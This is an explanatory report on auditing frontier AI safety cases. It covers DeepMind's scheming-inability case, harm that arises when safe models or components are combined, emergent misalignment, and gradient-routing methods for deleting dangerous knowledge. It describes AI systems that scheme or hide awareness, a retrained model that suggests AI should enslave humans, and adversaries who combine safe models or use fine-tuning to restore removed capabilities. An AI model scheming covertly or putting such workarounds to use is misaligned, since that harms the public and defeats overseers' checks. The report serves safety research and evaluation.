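Google DeepMind's 2025 safety case argues that Gemini 2.5 cannot cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing aims its developers do not want. It divides this into two claims, that the model lacks the necessary stealth and that it lacks the necessary awareness of its own situation. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) concludes that the evidence does not yet justify the claim in its strong form. Dividing the claim made two gaps in the evidence easier to find but did not close them. First, DeepMind's researchers had listed three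 elements of situational awareness, including a model's ability to use facts about language models to its advantage, but did not argue that their tests covered all three. Second, the tests couldn't distinguish a model that lacked awareness from one that had it and chose not to act on it.

Engineers and researchers who developed safety cases in older industries have a broader complaint. Feakins and colleagues object to proposals for separate safety cases about stages such as pretraining, because decisions at one stage affect the risks at others. They also criticise developers for concentrating on tests just before release. They argue that an aerospace design is safe because of engineering decisions throughout its development, not merely because test flights did not crash. Habli and colleagues similarly criticise assessing a model's capabilities apart from any particular use. Habli is an author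 of both papers, so the two criticisms are not fully independent.

This criticism is of completing the modules without the argument that joins them, not of modules as such, since Habli and colleagues build a modular argument of their own. A developer with excellent evidence about every component of a model would face the same objection if the safety case did not also cover the training process, the surrounding software and the people using the model.

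In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) tested reusing a frontier developer's safety case. They tried to use DeepMind's case as one component of a case for RobotCorp, an imagined company that wanted Gemini 2.5 to write software for robots working alongside people. Barrett had also led the external review, so they already knew its objections when they began.

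The case did not transfer well. DeepMind's case covered use inside Google, where it could assume a certain quality of human oversight, but a customer receives the model without that oversight. The thresholds for harm also differed widely. The reviewers took DeepMind's "severe harm" to mean more than $1 billion, whereas RobotCorp wanted to keep losses from faulty code below $10 million and the risk of injury very low. DeepMind's case also had unresolved objections, some of which DeepMind had identified itself. For example, Barrett and colleagues list the objection that the claims about stealth and situational awareness rely on the same testing method, so an error in the method could undermine both.

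The team eventually gave up on approving the coding agent and considered the smaller decision of whether to invest in better controls and more evidence. Even their draft argument for those controls had a problem similar to the self-checking pair's. They claimed that four properties were jointly sufficient for safety, but nobody had shown that the properties could not fail from a common cause.

Barrett and colleagues recommend that AI developers give customers component safety cases like those that aviation, rail and car manufacturers already expect. Each would state the conditions under which the safety claim holds, describe known ways the model can fail, and give test results for an identified version. They report that frontier developers do not currently provide these safety cases. The version matters because, as Lee, Zhu and colleagues point out, a model may change without notice to the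 companies that build on it. RobotCorp's draft case covered three months, and even a move from Gemini 2.5 to Gemini 2.6 would require the company to validate the system again before the agent could add code to its products.

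## Checking for harm that comes from interactions

A safety case built from results about individual components can fail even if every result is correct. Two harmless components may be dangerous together, and some harmful tendencies may not belong to any single component. Components can also mask one another's effects, which makes testing them one at a time misleading.

### Two safe parts, one unsafe whole

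Spera (2026), in *Safety is Non-Compositional*, gives the smallest possible example of the problem. Spera describes an AI system by its abilities and by rules for which abilities make others available. Suppose that $u_1$ and $u_2$ are permitted, $f$ is forbidden, and the only rule is

$$\{u_1, u_2\} \rightarrow f.$$

The rule needs both abilities, so a system with only $u_1$ or only $u_2$ can never reach $f$, but a system with both can. For example, one AI agent might be able to read a company's secret files but not send messages, while another can send messages but not read the files. Neither can leak a secret alone, but together they can.

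Spera acknowledges that the mathematics is old. Work on logic programming from the 1970s contains the same result, and security researchers have spent decades studying attackers who combine permissions. The theorem is useful mainly because it identifies the cause as rules with two or more conditions. If every rule had one condition, a combined system could reach only what one of its parts could reach alone, so checking the parts separately would be enough.

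Rules with several conditions seem to be common. Spera examined 900 records of AI agents using several tools, taken from two public benchmarks, and found that 42.6% contained a step that needed two or more earlier results. Most such steps are probably harmless, such as booking a flight, which might need both a price and a visa check, so the figure doesn't measure how often combinations cause harm.

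An auditor would like a list of the minimal unsafe sets, which are sets of abilities that can reach something forbidden but become safe if any one ability is removed. With that list, checking a new combination is quick, because a combination is unsafe exactly when it contains a set on the list. Spera states that deciding whether a set belongs on the list is coNP-complete, which would make a fast general method unlikely. This appears to be a mistake, because the paper also gives a fast algorithm for finding everything a set of abilities can reach, and an auditor could run it once on the full set and once with each ability removed. The real difficulty is that the list can be very long, since 20 abilities can have up to 184,756 minimal unsafe sets.

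Spera also proves that detecting whether a combination produces any new ability is P-complete. This means a computer can do it in reasonable time, but probably can't do it much faster by dividing the work among many processors. Spera takes this as a formal reason why checking the parts separately isn't enough.

All these calculations start from a complete list of rules. A developer can write such a list for software tools with documented inputs, but nobody has one for the components inside a trained model.

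#### Combining whole models

Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2025), in *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*, found the same problem between separate models. Adversaries who combined two models could produce several kinds of harmful output at much higher rates than with either model alone. In the largest reported gain, a pair succeeded 43% of the time at a task where neither model exceeded about 3%. A model can contribute to such a combination without producing a harmful output itself.

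Testing models one at a time therefore underestimates the risk, and a new release can make an unchanged older model more dangerous. Jones and colleagues recommend testing combinations for as long as a model is in use. Modules inside a model would not remove this problem, because the harm comes from combining the model with others.

### Counting pairs and triples

The invented model has 20 components with 10 states each. To check every group of $t$ components in every joint state, the auditor needs

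$$\binom{20}{t} \times 10^t$$

checks. At one per second, the pairs would take about five hours, the triples 13 days and the groups of six more than 1,200 years.

| Components in a group | Groups | Joint states to check | Whole-model tests, at the very least |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 200 | 10 |
| 2 | 190 | 19,000 | 100 |
| 3 | 1,140 | 1.14 million | 1,000 |
| 4 | 4,845 | 48 million | 10,000 |
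| 6 | 38,760 | 39 billion | 1 million |

The numbers in the last column are much smaller because each test of the whole model puts all 20 components into some state, and so covers one joint state of every group. In software engineering, a covering array is a set of tests that covers every joint state of every group of a given size. In *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing* (2004), Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo used an example with the same numbers, a device with 20 inputs and 10 possible values for each. One tool covered all the pairs in 180 tests, and they estimated that covering all the groups of four would take about 20,000.

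So the auditor could cover every pair with fewer tests than the 200 needed to check each component alone. But this works only if the auditor can put the components into chosen states. A tester can set a device's inputs freely, but the states of a model's components depend on the text it receives and on one another. The auditor could overwrite the components' activity, but some of the resulting combinations might never occur in use.

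Tests that cover all pairs also leave most three-way combinations untested. A set of 180 tests can include at most 180 of the 1,000 joint states of any three components, so it would probably miss a danger that arises only when three components are in particular states. With finer divisions, the number of combinations soon becomes unmanageable. The 10,000 pieces that VPD found in a small language model form about 167 billion triples, even before counting their states.

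The guarantee also depends on how the auditor divides the model into components. *M³-Test* (2026) makes this point about tests of models that answer questions about images. If the auditor merged the 20 components into 10 larger ones with 100 states each, covering all pairs would mean checking $45 \times 10{,}000 = 450{,}000$ joint states, and would also cover some combinations of four original components. A claim to have tested "all pairs" therefore means little unless the auditor describes the components.

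### How many factors do real failures involve?

Whether pairs or triples are enough depends on how many components have to combine to cause harm. For ordinary software, the answer is reassuring. Kuhn, Kacker and Lei (2010), in *Practical Combinatorial Testing*, collected data on how many conditions had to hold at once to trigger known failures:

| Failures that need at most | Medical devices | Web browser | Web server | NASA database | Network security |
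|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 condition | 66% | 29% | 42% | 68% | 17% |
| 2 conditions | 97% | 76% | 70% | 93% | 62% |
| 3 conditions | 99% | 95% | 89% | 98% | 87% |
| 4 conditions | 100% | 97% | 96% | 100% | 98% |
| 6 conditions | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Some serious failures needed only one condition, such as the zero in a database field that once disabled the warship USS Yorktown. But testing only pairs of conditions would have missed more than a third of the network security failures. The US standards agency NIST, which published these data, recommends covering all groups of four to six conditions for high assurance. NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance* adds that even this cannot guarantee finding every defect.

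The data cover only failures that people had noticed and could explain. In the study of medical devices, only 109 of 342 recalls had enough information to count the conditions. Failures that depend on many conditions are harder to reproduce, so they may be more common among the other 233.

#### Why learned systems may differ

Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo limited their conclusion to software whose variables take a few discrete values and whose behaviour does not depend on complex sequences of events. A language model's internal activity varies continuously, and an AI agent's behaviour depends heavily on the sequence of its earlier actions. Grouping the activity into 10 states solves the problem of continuous values only if all the activity within a state has the same consequences.

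A more basic difference between conventional programs and transformers is how they make decisions. The 2010 guide suggests that software failures involve few variables because branching statements in code depend on few variables. Of 7,685 branching statements in aircraft software, 74% depended on one variable and 98% on at most three. A neuron in a transformer can add up thousands of numbers to produce its output. In the VPD experiments, predicting the word "her" fairly robustly took 150 components. This removes much of the reason to expect that dangerous behaviour needs six or fewer components to combine, though it does not prove that it needs 150.

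Some evidence points the other way. *ProxySPEX* (2025) reports that interactions in language models are often hierarchical, meaning that when several things interact, smaller groups of them usually interact too. If this held for dangerous interactions, testing pairs would often give warning of a dangerous triple. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) found attention heads important for mathematics without modelling interactions between heads. Its method searched all 1,024 heads of Llama 3.1 8B with 300 evaluations and did about as well as ProxySPEX did with 500 evaluations on 96 heads.

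These results concern the interactions that matter most for ordinary performance, while an auditor worries about rare exceptions. A method can find the heads that do most of the mathematics and still miss a combination that matters once in a million uses. Kuhn's findings are therefore a good reason to test pairs and triples of components in a model, but only weak support for leaving larger groups untested. *TestifAI* (2026) points out that combinatorial testing assumes that most failures come from small groups. To justify this assumption for language models, researchers would need to collect known failures and count how many components each requires, as Kuhn and colleagues did for software.

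### Harm that belongs to no component

Counting groups also assumes that harm comes from particular components in particular states, but it may instead come from a general disposition. Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), a summary of research published in *Nature*, describes how Betley and colleagues trained OpenAI's older model GPT-4o on 6,000 programming tasks with insecure answers. The model then wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time, as intended. But it also gave misaligned answers to about 20% of a selected set of questions unrelated to programming, compared with 0% for the original model. One answer suggested that AI should enslave humans. Researchers call this effect emergent misalignment.

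The rate depends on the questions. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) reports that the 20% came from eight selected questions and that the rate was 6% on a set of 48. When Betley and colleagues trained a model on the same kind of flawed code presented as material for a security course, most of the effect disappeared, so the code alone does not explain it. An auditor who rechecked only a programming module, assuming that programming data would change nothing else, would have missed the most alarming result.

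#### Tracing the disposition

Later work found that much of this disposition can be located. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) compared GPT-4o's internal activity before and after training it on bad advice. The researchers used a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features, selected the 1,000 whose activity had risen the most, and artificially strengthened each one to see whether the model misbehaved. Ten features controlled misalignment most strongly. Strengthening one of these, which the researchers named the "toxic persona", made the original model misaligned, while weakening it suppressed misalignment in the retrained models.

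Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, looked for the attention heads involved. They trained three copies of a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, on different kinds of harmful advice and ranked 368 heads in each by how much they pushed the model's activity in a misaligned direction. They then replaced the outputs of the top five heads with those from the original model:

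| Harmful advice used in training | Misaligned answers | With the top five heads replaced | With five random heads replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
| Finance | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
| Extreme sports | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

Three of the top five heads were the same in all three copies. This is good evidence for localisation, although each percentage comes from 144 answers to only nine prompts. Between a quarter and three fifths of the misalignment remained, so an auditor could not treat the five heads as a module containing all of it.

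Attempts to block the disposition during training have had similar results. In *BLOCK-EM*, Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026) penalised a model whenever training strengthened selected features linked to misalignment. This reduced emergent misalignment by up to 95%, but the misalignment returned when training went on for much longer. Their evidence suggests that it returned through other features or layers.

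Nadaf found a small set of directions in the residual stream of Qwen2.5-14B that distinguish reckless speakers from careful ones and were present before any harmful training. Removing them throughout training cut misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while removing random directions made no difference. But removing the reckless-versus-careful directions also stopped the model from learning the narrow behaviour the training was meant to teach. When Nadaf edited the weights after training instead, the disposition persisted in all three attempts. In the clearest case, about 97% of the signal reappeared in the directions the edit had cleared.

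A disposition can therefore be easy to locate without being a module. A direction in the residual stream is narrow, but many components can write to and read from it. Auditors could monitor such a direction, or use it to predict which kinds of training will make a model misaligned, but they should not expect to find the disposition inside one of 20 components.

#### One disposition or several?

Auditing would be easier if all misalignment used the same few directions. In the three copies of Qwen2.5-3B, heads transplanted from one copy often had similar effects in another, which suggests considerable overlap. By contrast, *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026) examined misalignment from a different kind of training and found directions specific to each subject, with no single "evilness" vector.

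Models with nearly the same overall rate of misalignment can also misbehave in very different ways. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) found this in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, when they trained eight models on 13 datasets and measured eight kinds of misbehaviour, including deception, sycophancy and hostility to humans. They also point out that reported rates depend on the grading model and the chosen thresholds, and that the cause of emergent misalignment is still disputed. An auditor who found the toxic persona feature inactive would have evidence against one kind of misalignment, but would still need to test for the others.

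### When components hide one another's effects

Auditors mainly measure a component's contribution by ablating it, but ablation can understate the contribution when other components compensate. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reports that when researchers ablated one attention layer of a language model, another layer increased its effect and partly made up for the loss. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) found similar compensation in several models, but described it as imperfect and noisy, with its size varying between attention heads.

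*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) suggests that the compensating parts were already working against the ablated part. This is a simpler explanation than learned repair, which seems odd because the model never suffers such damage in training. Suppose that component 7 of the invented model adds 5 to the score of a dangerous answer, and that component 12 responds to component 7's signal by subtracting 2. If the auditor ablates component 7, component 12 has nothing to respond to and stops subtracting, so the score falls by 3 instead of 5. The auditor could mistake this smaller drop for repair by component 12.

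To test this explanation, Ahmad and colleagues varied the strength of a signal instead of just deleting it. They asked four models, with 7 to 9 billion parameters, whether factual statements were true. In each model, one or two neurons carried just over half of the effect on the verdict. The researchers set the signal from these neurons to a level $\lambda$, where 1 is normal, 0 is absent and −1 is reversed. They predicted that the contribution of another part $r$ would follow a straight line,

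$$E_r(\lambda) = \mathrm{own}_r + \gamma_r\lambda,$$

where $\mathrm{own}_r$ is what the part contributes regardless of the signal and $\gamma_r$ is how strongly it responds. A part that switched on only after damage would not follow a straight line. Of the 81 parts that the signal could reach, 68 responded reliably, 52 of them by opposing it and 16 by reinforcing it. Lines fitted at three levels also predicted the contributions at levels the researchers had held back.

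This is encouraging for auditors, because a fixed response is much easier to allow for than an unpredictable repair. The weights also partly predicted the strength of the response (a correlation of 0.73), though not its direction. But the researchers chose parts whose effect on words for truth and falsehood was easy to read, and the straight line held only for levels between −1 and 1. Compensation may be less regular for a complicated ability such as planning an experiment.

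### What an auditor can do

#### Test pairs of ablations

Ablating components in pairs can reveal what single ablations hide. Let $d_i$ and $d_j$ be the drops in a score after ablating components $i$ and $j$ separately, and $d_{ij}$ the drop after ablating both. Their interaction is

$$I_{ij} = d_{ij} - d_i - d_j.$$

In the example above, ablating component 7 lowers the score by 3, ablating component 12 raises it by 2, and ablating both lowers it by 3. The interaction is $3 - 3 - (-2) = 2$, which is the amount that component 12 had hidden. The same test detects duplicates. If two components hold the same dangerous knowledge, ablating either one alone may change nothing, but ablating both removes the ability.

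Each component in the invented model is either present or absent, so there are only 190 pairs to ablate. At an hour each, testing them would take eight days. Testing all of the roughly one million combinations of ablations at the same rate would take about 120 years. An auditor worried about component 7 could start with the 19 pairs and 171 triples that include it.

Pairs of ablations still can't show that a combination is safe, because they cover only the questions that the auditor asks.

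#### Restrict the interfaces

A developer can also reduce the number of possible interactions. If each component of the invented model could exchange information with only three others, the model would have 30 connected pairs instead of 190, and 3,000 joint states instead of 19,000. This requires real barriers between components, which transformers lack. The auditor would also still have to examine indirect paths through other components.

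Barriers inside a model can't stop a user from combining its outputs later. Even if two components never interact, one could supply half of a dangerous answer in one conversation and the other could supply the rest in another. To prevent that, the developer would need to restrict the outputs or monitor them across conversations.

#### Keep testing the whole system

Whole-system tests can catch a harmful interaction even if the auditor doesn't know which components cause it. They can also take fewer tests than checking each combination separately. If all joint states of the invented model were equally likely, a random test would have a 1 in 1,000 chance of putting three given components into a particular dangerous state. About 3,000 random tests would then have a 95% chance of including that state, while covering every triple separately would take 1.14 million checks. A danger that needs six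 components would take about 3 million random tests for the same chance.

However, real inputs don't produce all joint states equally often, and an attacker will look for the rare ones. A list of components can help an auditor find what the tests have missed. They can record the components' states during ordinary tests, work out which pairs of states have never occurred together, and write new tests to produce them. NIST offers software that measures this kind of coverage for ordinary programs.

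High test coverage does not show that a model is safe. M³-Test cites research in which covering more of a network's neurons did not reliably expose more defects, so it judges its own tests by the failures they find. Tests with high coverage could still miss emergent misalignment, in which models retrained on a narrow task gave harmful answers to questions about unrelated subjects. After any retraining, even on a narrow task, the auditor should therefore repeat broad tests of behaviour as well as the tests for the components the training was meant to change.

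## Removing a capability by deleting its component

Deleting component 7 of the invented model would remove its knowledge of pathogens only if that component held all of it. Ordinary training doesn't gather knowledge into one place like this, so the developer has to arrange it before training starts. The procedure has five steps:

1. **Choose the domain.** It should be narrow enough that most users won't miss it, such as virology rather than the whole of biology.
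2. **Label the data.** A person or a classifier marks the training texts that belong to the domain.
3. **Restrict the training.** Texts from the domain change mainly the weights of one module, which the developer has set aside for them.
4. **Delete the module.** The developer can also keep it and switch it off for most users.
5. **Test what remains.** The developer measures what the model still knows about the domain, how well it does at everything else, and how quickly further training brings the lost knowledge back.

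The relearning test is included because a model can retain knowledge that no longer appears in its outputs. This is a common result of post-hoc unlearning, which modifies an already trained model so that it stops showing certain knowledge.

A developer with good labels could leave the dangerous texts out of training, which is called data filtering. Researchers treat it as the standard for removal because a filtered model never learned from those texts. But filtering produces one fixed model, so a developer who wanted to offer virology to vetted laboratories would have to train a second model. Filtering also depends heavily on the labels, since the model learns from every dangerous text that the classifier fails to label.

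### Which weights learn from which text

Training changes each weight according to its gradient, which measures how a small change in that weight would affect the prediction error, or loss. Gradient routing multiplies the gradients by a mask that depends on the text:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\; m(x)\odot\nabla_\theta L(x).$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the weights, $L(x)$ for the loss on text $x$ and $\eta$ for the size of the training step. The mask $m(x)$ is 1 for weights that the text should update and 0 for the rest. The mask limits only these updates, so the model can still use all its weights to predict the text.

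Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024) introduced the method in *Gradient Routing*. Two later versions changed the rules. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, developed selective gradient masking (SGTM), which reserves a few attention heads and MLP neurons in every layer. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, developed gradient-routed auxiliary modules (GRAM), which add a small extra MLP to every layer for each domain. If $E_0$ is the ordinary MLP and $E_1, \dots, E_n$ are the extra ones, the layer computes

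$$E_0(h) + \sum_{i=1}^{n} m_i\,E_i(h),$$

where $m_i$ is 1 if module $i$ is on and 0 if it is off. There is no learned router as in a mixture of experts. The label decides which module is on during training, and the developer decides during use.

| Training text | Cloud and colleagues | SGTM | GRAM (800-million-parameter model) |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the domain | All weights predict. In chosen layers, the original neurons learn little or nothing and the added ones learn normally | All weights predict, but only the module learns | The shared weights and the domain's module predict. The module always learns, and the shared weights learn half the time |
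| Known to be harmless | All weights predict and learn | The rest of the model predicts and learns with the module off | The shared weights predict and learn. A fifth of the time, one random module joins in |
| Unlabelled | Same as harmless text | All weights predict and learn | All weights predict and learn, in a separate test with half the labels missing |

Under the original rule for harmless text, general text also used the reserved neurons, so the model could come to depend on them. Cloud and colleagues tried the method on a model with 700 million parameters, using very crude labels. They routed just 20 tokens, such as "virus", "genome" and "vaccine", to 80 neurons in each of the first eight layers. Deleting those neurons raised the loss on general web text by 1.94, more than the 1.69 increase on texts about hazardous biology. The difference they wanted appeared after they retrained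 the model for 32 steps on general text and then tried to restore its biology with two hazardous texts. The loss was then 0.03 above its original level on general text and 0.18 above on hazardous biology.

SGTM avoids this dependence by switching the module off for texts known to be harmless, so the rest of the model learns to work without it. It also closes a gap in the original masks, which let some weights outside the module learn from the domain. SGTM's mask covers the rest of the model in every layer. For labelled text, this answers the objection that earlier layers would learn the dangerous material too. GRAM deliberately allows some learning outside the module to improve performance when the module is on.

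### Removing biology from a Wikipedia model

Shilov and colleagues trained a model with 254 million parameters on 3.7 billion tokens of English Wikipedia, and chose biology as the domain to remove. They labelled the articles using Wikipedia's own topic classifier. The module to be deleted consisted of one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 4,096 MLP neurons in each layer. They treated only a random tenth of the non-biology articles as known to be harmless. They left the rest unlabelled, so the module could also learn from any biology in an article on, say, medicine.

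The SGTM paper compared SGTM with two filters. The weak filter left out the biology articles, while the strict one also left out medicine, chemistry, and earth and environment. The paper also applied RMU, a post-hoc unlearning method, to an ordinary model.

A deleted module can make a model look more ignorant than it is, because the damage may give certain words absurdly low probabilities. Shilov and colleagues therefore fitted one correction for each token in the vocabulary before measuring the loss. They then converted each loss into a computing penalty, meaning how much less computation an ordinary model would have needed to do equally well. For biology, the penalty was 99% with SGTM and 95 to 96% with the filters, so all three models knew very little. They differed more in what else they lost:

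| Method | Penalty on neighbouring fields | Penalty on general knowledge | Fine-tuning steps to relearn biology |
|---|---|---|---|
| SGTM | 38% | 5–6% | 350 |
| Weak filter | 7% | −10% | 325 |
| Strict filter | 67% | −15% | 350 |
| RMU (post-hoc unlearning) | – | – | 50 |

The filtered models have negative penalties on general knowledge because they trained on other subjects in the time saved on biology. The last column shows how much fine-tuning (further training on chosen texts) each model needed to match an ordinary model in biology. The SGTM model needed about 92 million tokens of biology, two thirds of the amount in the original training data. The RMU model needed only 13 million, so it had evidently kept much of the biology knowledge it seemed to have lost.

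SGTM resists relearning partly because it produces a slightly weaker model. When Shilov and colleagues started the filtered models from earlier checkpoints that matched the SGTM model's general ability, the SGTM model took about as long to relearn biology as the weakly filtered one. Its biology knowledge also recovered faster at first than the weakly filtered model's, which suggests that deletion had removed some of that knowledge only superficially.

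SGTM's 38% penalty on neighbouring fields could be a serious problem for a commercial model, because people who use it for medicine or chemistry would probably notice. But the strict filter's penalty was much larger, at 67%, and the filter removed slightly less biology.

SGTM in this form is also a poor way to offer biology capability to trusted users. Even with the module on, the model had an 85% penalty on biology, so it had never learned the subject well. Looser masks and a larger module reduced this penalty to 30%, but the penalty after deletion also fell, from 99% to 88%. A developer who wants to offer the model both with and without the module therefore has to accept weaker biology in the first or less safety in the second.

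### What unlabelled text teaches the rest of the model

Gradient routing can work even when many labels are missing, which is its main advantage over filtering. Cloud and colleagues attribute this to an effect they call absorption. Training on labelled texts gives the module features that are useful across the whole domain. When the model later trains on an unlabelled text from that domain, those features already help to predict it, which leaves less error for other weights to correct. The knowledge therefore continues to collect in the module.

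Cloud and colleagues trained a 303-million-parameter model and routed only the token "California" to one dimension of the residual stream. Afterwards, that dimension was also closely associated with "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento".

Shilov and colleagues measured how much of an unlabelled domain escapes absorption. They defined leakage as

$$\text{leakage} = \frac{\text{domain tokens that would teach an ordinary model as much}}{\text{unlabelled domain tokens in the training data}}.$$

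Filtering has a leakage of 1 by definition, because a filtered model learns from a missed text exactly as an ordinary model would. The test of SGTM's leakage used a model with 64 million parameters, trained on children's stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the domain to remove. In this test, 20% of the Spanish text, or 144 million tokens, had no labels. After deletion, the model predicted Spanish as well as an ordinary model trained on all the English and 965,000 tokens of Spanish, so the leakage was $965{,}000/144{,}000{,}000 \approx 0.007$. It stayed between 0.005 and 0.02 with up to 40% of the labels missing. Among models with 8 to 64 million parameters, the larger ones had lower leakage.

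Suppose the invented model's training data contain a billion tokens about pathogens and the classifier misses a tenth of them. A model trained on the filtered data would learn from 100 million dangerous tokens. With a leakage of 0.007, the invented model without component 7 would know about as much as if it had read 700,000 of them, or roughly half a million words. That is a great improvement, but it could still fill several textbooks, so the safety case would have to include an argument that this much reading isn't enough to be dangerous.

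The Spanish experiment was also an easy case. Spanish and English share few words, while texts on dangerous and harmless virology share most of theirs. Shilov and colleagues withheld labels at random, but a real classifier is more likely to miss particular kinds of text, such as informal discussions that avoid technical terms. If the classifier missed nearly all of these discussions, the module might never learn the features needed to absorb them. Roland and colleagues list such non-random errors among the questions for future research.

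It is also not entirely clear why absorption works so well. In the bilingual model, unlabelled Spanish changed the Spanish module much more than unlabelled English did, as the explanation predicts. But both languages changed the rest of the model by similar amounts. Shilov and colleagues suggest that the direction of the changes matters as well as their size.

### Four modules that users can have or not have

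SGTM offers a model with or without one domain. GRAM is meant for access control, giving each user only the capabilities that user needs and can be trusted with. For example, a biosecurity laboratory could have virology without cyberattack skills, and a security firm could have the reverse. Filtering would require a separate model for each.

Roland and colleagues report performance as a compute ratio, which shows how far through training an ordinary model was when it reached the same loss. A ratio of 1 matches the fully trained model, and 0.5 matches it halfway. They began with a model of 26 million parameters trained on children's stories about 48 topics, four of which had their own modules:

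| Method | General text | Topics kept | Topics removed | Removed topics after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRAM | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| Filtering | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| Low-rank adapters | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| MaxEnt (post-hoc unlearning) | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.98 |

A ratio of 0.77 for a removed topic nearly matches the 0.78 scored by filtered models that had never read a story labelled with the topic. A model without the topic can still predict much of a story about aliens, because most of it is ordinary English. The effect of removal is clearer in the stories the model writes. Given an opening in which a boy wakes before dawn to a strange whirring noise, GRAM wrote about a small glowing alien when its alien module was on and about tiny robots working in the fields when it was off.

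The more realistic test used a model with 800 million parameters, trained on 16 billion tokens of general web text, code and scientific papers, and about 40 million tokens from each of four domains: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. Lisp stood in for specialised code that a company might want to keep private. Deleting GRAM's modules removed these abilities about as well as filtering did, and fine-tuning restored them about as slowly. General performance stayed close to that of the ordinary model. Fine-tuning mostly undid MaxEnt's unlearning, as it had with the stories.

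Roland and colleagues compared five configurations, one with all four modules off and four with a single module on. Filtering needed five training runs to match them, while GRAM needed one run, with the same computation as an ordinary model. With only the virology module on, the model kept virology and lost cybersecurity. With only the cybersecurity module on, it kept cybersecurity and lost virology. This closely resembles a double dissociation, in a far larger model than the recurrent networks that gave the clearest earlier examples. It shows that a developer can train functions to be separable, but not that they would separate without that training.

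Because each module can be on or off, four modules allow $2^4 = 16$ configurations. The model did as well on virology with all four modules on as with the virology module alone, although all four had never been on together during training on labelled text. This is encouraging, but a developer would still need to test the ten configurations with two or three modules on. A module can also run at partial strength. As Roland and colleagues raised a module's weight from 0 to 1, performance in its domain improved steadily and general performance barely changed.

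Increasing the number of modules in the story model to 20, to match the number of components in the invented model, left general performance at about 0.88. The kept topics scored around 0.9. Removal became slightly less complete, probably because each module had fewer stories to learn from. Each of the 20 modules can be kept or removed, which allows more than a million configurations, so an auditor could check only a few. A developer could make the audit easier by offering a short list of approved configurations.

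#### Half the labels missing

In another test, Roland and colleagues withheld half the labels from models with 400 million parameters. Filtering and low-rank adapters treated unlabelled text as general text, and both scored 0.85 on the removed domains. GRAM kept all its modules on for unlabelled text and scored 0.60, so its removal was much more complete. But its general score was lower, at 0.96 against 0.99 for filtering.

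Good results in this test required shrinking each module from 10% of the ordinary MLP's size to 1.25%. A developer would therefore have to decide how much to trust the labels before choosing the module size, or first try several sizes on small models.

#### Larger models

Roland and colleagues repeated the main experiment at seven sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. GRAM closely matched filtering at every size. As the models grew, both fell further behind an ordinary model of the same size in the removed domains. This is probably because small models mostly learn general features of language from a virology paper, while large ones learn more of the virology, which they can't learn from general text.

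These results are less certain for the largest models, where there was only one run per size. At 5 billion parameters, GRAM's score on the domain it kept was unexpectedly high. Roland and colleagues attribute this to changing how they combined gradients from different texts without readjusting another setting that affects how much each module learns.

### Low-rank adapters do nearly as well

A developer can get much of the same benefit more simply with low-rank adapters (LoRA), which are small additions to a model's weight matrices. The developer trains the main model on general text only, freezes it, and then trains a separate adapter for each domain. Deleting an adapter returns the model to its state before it was trained on that domain.

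In the 800-million-parameter test, this did about as well as GRAM on general text, kept domains and removed domains. At sizes up to 5 billion parameters, it also stayed as close to filtering's results as GRAM did. Results hardly changed when Roland and colleagues built GRAM's modules as adapters and the adapters as small MLPs, so the training procedure seems to matter more than the type of module.

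GRAM's modules worked well together, whereas performance generally fell when several adapters were on at once. GRAM also removed much more of a capability than adapters did when half the labels were missing. Roland and colleagues don't yet know why GRAM's modules combine better. They add that their test suited adapters, which had little text to learn and might do worse with much more.

An adapter is probably the best starting point for a developer with accurate labels and one sensitive domain. It also gives the auditor a simpler argument, because the main model was never trained on text with that label. With GRAM, the shared weights were trained on half the labelled batches, so the auditor needs measurements to show that those weights retained little. GRAM becomes more attractive when the labels are poor or users need several domains together.

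No developer is known to use GRAM in a product. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* describes the results as preliminary and says the company has not applied the method to any of its production models and may never do so. Roland and colleagues expect the method to take considerable engineering work and add complexity that developers may prefer to avoid.

### What the model may still be able to do

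#### Bigger models know more even after deletion

The finding that removal improves with size is based on compute ratios, which compare each model with an ordinary model of the same size. In absolute terms, as Roland and colleagues point out, bigger models are still better at the removed domains than smaller ones. The 5-billion-parameter model took about 10,000 times as much computation to train as the 50-million-parameter model. Even if deletion had set its virology performance back to the level it reached a tenth of the way through training, that level would represent about 1,000 times as much computation as the smallest model's entire training.

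A safety case claim such as "this model cannot help an amateur make a pathogen" depends on what the model can do after deletion, not on how far it lags behind a version with the module on. Likewise, showing that GRAM matches a filtered model doesn't help much if the filtered model is itself dangerous.

#### The attacks were small

Roland and colleagues tried to restore each removed domain by fine-tuning on half a million tokens, whatever the model's size. That was about 22% of the domain's original training text for the smallest model and only 0.2% for the largest. Some of the apparent increase in robustness must come from this difference, as they acknowledge. An attacker with the weights could collect many more virology papers, and Roland and colleagues expect a larger attack to partly restore the knowledge even in a filtered model.

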